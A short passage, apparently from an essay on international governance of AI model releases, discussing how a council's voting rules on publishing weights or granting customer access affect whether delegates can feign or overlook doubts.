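Publishing weights will often fall under the last of these, because no one can withdraw weights once they are published. Customer access will usually allow one of the others. Delegates could use these options only if the council's rules let any delegate put a narrower proposal to a vote. If one state can block a decision, a delegate may claim not to understand when her government simply dislikes the project. If a majority is enough, the others can ignore her genuine doubts. Requiring her to say what she doesn't understand, and what would resolve it, would make it harder for her to fake doubts and for the others to ignore real ones.
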